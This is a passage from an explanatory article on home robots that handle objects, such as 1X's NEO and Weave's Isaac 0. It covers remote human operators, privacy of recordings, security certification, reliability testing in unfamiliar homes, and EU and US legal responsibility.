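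A former tester at a rival firm told Fell that the standard requires certain security features to be present but doesn't explicitly require them to work correctly. A certificate also describes the product as it was on one date, and any later software update can introduce new faults. The label therefore doesn't assure buyers that nobody can break in.

Testing the robot can also miss problems elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* describes a security review of a Roomba i3 that the foundation commissioned in 2022. The reviewers found no issues. They may well have been right about the robot, but the leaked images had got out through people paid to label pictures. The flaw in the Romo system was also on DJI's side. A useful certificate would have to cover the company's servers and contractors as well as the machine.

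The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts legal duties on makers of connected products. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026, according to the Irish government page *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from NCSC Ireland. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, and a full notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. For an exploited weakness, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

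If these rules had applied in 2024, the Ecovacs takeovers would probably have triggered them once the company knew that attackers were exploiting a weakness. Giese's email the previous December might not have, because nobody was known to be using the weakness he had found. The duty to properly handle such weaknesses is in the rest of the Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

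Those later requirements will mostly not apply to robots already in people's homes. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under the Act only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The exception is the reporting duty, which covers older products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports. So if a family buys a robot vacuum this winter and attackers exploit a weakness in it in 2030, the manufacturer will have to report the attack once it finds out, but the Act may not require the company to supply a fix.

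## Who oversees a home robot that can handle objects?

Usually only the owner supervises a robot vacuum. Some makers of home robots with arms are adding a second supervisor, a remote operator, who is an employee or contractor who can see through the robot's cameras or steer it. The owner decides when the operator can connect, but the operator may see much more of what the robot does, especially when the owner is out.

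### Which robots are in people's homes?

Apart from vacuums with a small arm, few robots that handle objects seem to have reached paying customers by late 2026. The clearest exception is Isaac 0, a laundry-folding machine from the startup Weave Robotics. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports that Weave announced it on 11 February 2026 at roughly $8,000 and said its first customers already had it at home.

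Judging by Weave's own figures, there don't seem to have been many of these machines by the summer. The technology site New Atlas reports the company's claim that Isaac 0 had folded customers' clothes for more than 2,000 hours since the launch, in homes and businesses across California. From a rough calculation, the reporter suspected that few machines were at work, or that they had shipped only recently. If the total covers about 20 weeks, it averages about 100 hours a week, which could come from about 33 households running the machine for three hours each or three businesses running it for 33 hours each.

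The best-known home robot with arms is NEO, a two-legged machine from 1X that stands 5 feet 6 inches tall. 1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys a place on a waiting list, and 1X does not promise when it will invite the customer to buy. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gave a price of $20,000, with the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States.

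A year later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", although 1X's chief executive had promised to get robots into homes before the end of the year. Some employees already had a detached NEO head. In a company video, someone asks one of these heads to pick a film, and it starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. The head has no hands, so the video is little evidence of how the whole robot will handle objects in a kitchen.

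| Robot | Type | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac 0 | Fixed laundry folder | In some customers' homes since February |
| Isaac 1 | Wheeled, without fingers | On pre-order in July |
| NEO | Two-legged | On pre-order; still "upcoming" in early November |
| Optimus | Two-legged | Outside customers expected around the end of 2027 |

Weave's next model, Isaac 1, costs $7,999, folds laundry and tidies up (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). The first outside customers for Tesla's robot, Optimus, will be companies with industrial jobs, not households. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla still has to improve the robot's hands and AI and make sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use.

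Films of robots doing chores are weak evidence that a product is ready, because they can leave out failed attempts. The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* reports that the American company Figure launched the robot with a film of household chores, and that its chief executive said nobody had steered the robot in it. But when TIME journalists visited, the robot kept dropping laundry, according to eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?*. The chief executive acknowledged that it was "not there yet".

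### How remote operation works

1X has described its arrangement in more detail than most. A chore that needs a person goes roughly like this:

1. The owner gives NEO a list of chores, through the app or by voice, and sets a time for them.
2. If the list includes a chore that NEO can't yet do, the owner books a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert.
3. At the agreed time, the operator connects and guides the robot through the chore.
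4. 1X uses data from such jobs to train the robot's software, unless the owner has opted out.

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through NEO's two cameras, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. The security site Red Hot Cyber adds that the operator can listen through the robot's microphones. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere, using the app and their own headset.

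1X's product page for NEO describes the robot as autonomous "by default", but The Jerusalem Post reports that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted human operators would do most of the work at first. Both can be true if NEO can do very few chores on its own. The launch statement promised three abilities from the first day: opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights. The product page's example of a job for an Expert is laundry, which is presumably closer to what people expect for $20,000.

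Like 1X, the Chinese maker Unitree relies on operators. It has told customers that most tasks will need remote control while its robots are being trained, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

Weave, by contrast, has operators step in when Isaac 0 gets stuck and correct the mistake live. According to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of earlier reporting, the machine folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself, while operators make short corrections on harder items such as trousers and pillowcases. The operators see limited camera images and diagnostic data, and the machine collects no sound. It also stays in one place, so it can't take its cameras into other rooms, such as the bathroom.

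### What the owner can forbid

NEO's owners will be able to choose when an operator may connect and which tasks the operator may do. 1X has also promised that nobody can take control without the owner's approval, that software can blur people in the picture, and that owners can mark rooms as no-go zones.

The Robot Report describes NEO's no-go zones as places the robot will never enter, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. The difference matters to a family that wants NEO to collect laundry from the bedroom by itself but doesn't want a stranger to see the room. A complete ban would mean fetching the laundry themselves, while a ban only on remote control would mean trusting that no operator was connected when the robot went in.

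Blurring has limits too, because it can hide a face but not a bank letter on the kitchen table or a conversation in the next room. Owners will probably have to clear away private things before a human operator connects, much as some people tidy up before a cleaner comes.

An owner can also approve a session without supervising it. Someone who approves a two-hour session and goes to work has decided who may steer the robot, but isn't watching what the operator does with it. Households could watch the first few sessions in person, but if attention fades as it did in the Atlanta study, most will stop within a couple of months.

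### What happens to the recordings

1X's published answers about recordings are incomplete. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's assurance that it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety, doesn't build profiles of owners or sell the data, and lets people opt out of helping to improve the robot. Owners who opt out still can't tell from this whether 1X keeps the pictures for some other purpose, or for how long.

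1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), updated the day before the launch, doesn't settle it either. It is written mainly for website visitors. It lists names, payment details and browsing records among the data 1X collects, but not video from inside a home. It sets no fixed date for deleting anything, and the criteria for keeping data include the company's "business interest". Buyers may get fuller terms later, since the pre-order agreement refers to separate terms of sale that 1X will present at purchase.

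Owners who object to a company training models on their data have reason to opt out before the first session. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on somebody's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She also said that police or a court may be able to demand recordings that an owner thinks of as private.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes, and 870 answered. Forty-seven per cent were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, 39% called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, and about 6% were happy for the robot to train in their home. People who follow a technology site are probably keener on gadgets than most, so the general public may be warier. But the question was hypothetical, and some respondents may change their minds when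 they actually have to choose between privacy and help with the housework.

### Who does which part of the job?

The owner of a robot vacuum filled all five of Sheridan's roles, but the owner of a NEO will probably split them with 1X, the company that makes it. The division below is inferred from what 1X has announced, because households have not yet had time to settle into a routine with the robot.

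| Role | Owner | Operator or company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Chooses the chores and the hours | Decides which chores it will support |
| Instruct | Sets limits in the app | Shows the robot how to do the chore |
| Monitor | Sees the result, and the app if they look | Sees the work through the cameras |
| Intervene | Can refuse or end a session | Corrects mistakes during the chore |
| Learn | Remembers what went wrong at home | Collects data from many homes |

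This arrangement has advantages. An operator who guides robots every day will soon know more about their faults than any owner, and can pass on a lesson from one home to thousands. Steering also keeps the operator more alert than watching would. As the robots improve, though, one operator may eventually watch ten that seldom need help, and the job would then be much more like the passive monitoring that Bainbridge warned about.

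The disadvantage is that operators can hide a robot's failures even from its owner. An owner who clears the floor for a vacuum knows they did it, but one who comes home to folded laundry can't tell from the laundry whether software or a person folded it. A New Atlas reporter made a related complaint about Isaac 0, finding its marketing indistinguishable from that of a fully autonomous robot.

Owners have a practical reason to care about the human help, because it costs money and may not last. If an operator earned $20 an hour and spent five hours a week on one home, the wages would come to about $433 a month. 1X plans to rent NEO out for $499 a month, which would leave $66 for the robot, repairs and everything else. The company would have to reduce the help, charge more for it, or lose money. If it reduced the help, a household that had never seen NEO work alone would only then learn how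 well it could.

After each chore, the app could show how many minutes a person had controlled the robot and what they had corrected. Owners could then see whether the robot was improving. Adding this record would take little work, since the company must already know when its staff are connected.

### How do they do in unfamiliar homes?

A robot that can unload one dishwasher may fail with another, because the racks, cupboards and plates are different. The most useful tests therefore take place in homes that were not part of the robot's training. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in such homes.

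The number of homes matters more in such a test than the number of attempts. A hundred successful runs in one kitchen would show that the robot is reliable there, but would give almost no evidence about other kitchens. If a robot works in three out of three new homes, it could still suit only 37% of homes, by the usual 95% standard. If it works in 30 out of 30, that lower limit rises to about 90%.

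There is much less early evidence on NEO. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes fell over and that it did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In January 2026, its manufacturer, 1X, claimed that NEO could now generate and carry out actions across countless scenarios. The claim appeared in a press release that also gave the price, and it needs support from a count of successes in strangers' homes. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but thought that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

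Isaac 0 avoids much of the problem by working in a 6-by-5-foot area that differs little from home to home. The owner gives up that floor space and carries the laundry to the machine, just as a dishwasher takes up space and has to be loaded. This arrangement may be why a folding machine reached customers before a walking robot.

Lambert reports that Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks outside people's homes, in what it calls an Optimus Academy. This spares households from being the training ground, but the robots won't practise around the people they would meet in a real home, such as toddlers. Børnich, by contrast, has argued that 1X can't improve its product without its customers' data.

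### Which habits carry over from robot vacuums?

Some habits will probably carry over from robot vacuums. People may stay home for the first runs, keep the robot out of difficult rooms, and leave one member of the household in charge of the app. No-go zones work much the same way for both machines. All of this is conjecture until somebody follows households with these robots for months, as the Atlanta and Swiss researchers did with the Roomba.

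An owner can prepare a room for a robot vacuum by picking up every sock, but can't prepare a kitchen for a robot that unloads the dishwasher by removing the glasses, because handling them is part of the robot's job. The owner could switch to plastic cups or keep the good china elsewhere. But a household that washes its fragile things by hand has taken back part of the chore, probably the part it most wanted to be rid of.

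Small error rates also add up when a chore has many steps. A robot that safely moves 99.5% of the items it picks up would mishandle an average of one item in every ten dishwasher loads of 20 items each.

chance of a load with no accident = 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The robot would drop or break something in about one load out of ten, or on about 35 days a year if the household ran the dishwasher daily. To reduce that to one accident in 100 loads, it would have to move about 99.95% of items safely. A vacuum that gets stuck that often wastes only a few minutes each time, but broken glass on the floor could injure a child.

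Hot or heavy objects add to the risk. 1X lists a payload of 18 pounds for NEO's arms, which is enough for a large pan of boiling water. The robot's soft body and covered joints are meant to protect people who bump into it or touch it, but they don't protect anyone from what it is carrying. It would be sensible to give such a robot towels to handle first, and to keep it away from the hob, at least while anyone else is in the kitchen.

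A robot that handles objects is also harder to stop safely. A stuck vacuum can wait until evening, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall over, and freezing while holding a full pan doesn't make anyone safer. Owners used to waiting for an alert would have to learn that some alerts need an immediate response, and that the right response may be to keep clear and let the operator finish.

What owners learn may also go out of date sooner. Weave updates Isaac 0's software every week, and 1X promises new abilities with every update. An owner who has learned that the robot can't manage pillowcases may be wrong a month later. An update could also make the robot worse at something it used to do well, and an owner who had stopped watching would notice only after it had broken things.

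### Who is legally responsible?

European law places most of the duties on companies rather than owners. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. However, it excludes household appliances for domestic use when the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum easily fits that exclusion, but it is less clear whether a walking robot that answers the front door counts as a household appliance. 1X's pre-order terms allow only personal, domestic use, which would support the argument that it does.

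Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand a system's limits, notice its faults and stop it. The Act generally classes AI built into a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside body's approval before sale and the AI either serves a safety function or is itself the regulated product, so a home robot is not automatically covered. These rules were originally due to apply to AI in products from August 2027, but the EU has since been revising the timetable.

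The Act largely excludes owners. Its duties for users fall on "deployers", a term that leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a parent who lets NEO unload the dishwasher has no duty under the Act to watch it. A company whose staff steer the robot is acting professionally, so it may count as a deployer as well as a manufacturer if the robot is high-risk, though a court might interpret the Act differently.

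None of this will help the first NEO owners much, because 1X plans to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to other markets from 2027. American privacy law varies by state, and TechRadar counted only 20 states with data privacy laws in 2025. Sony couldn't sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data.

1X's pre-order terms limit the company's total liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. They also state that the specifications on the website are a general illustration, not a warranty. These terms cover the pre-order, not how the robot later behaves in the home. Before paying the remaining $19,800, a buyer should check whether the terms of sale specify who pays for the damage if NEO drops a pan, and whether that changes if an operator was steering at the time.
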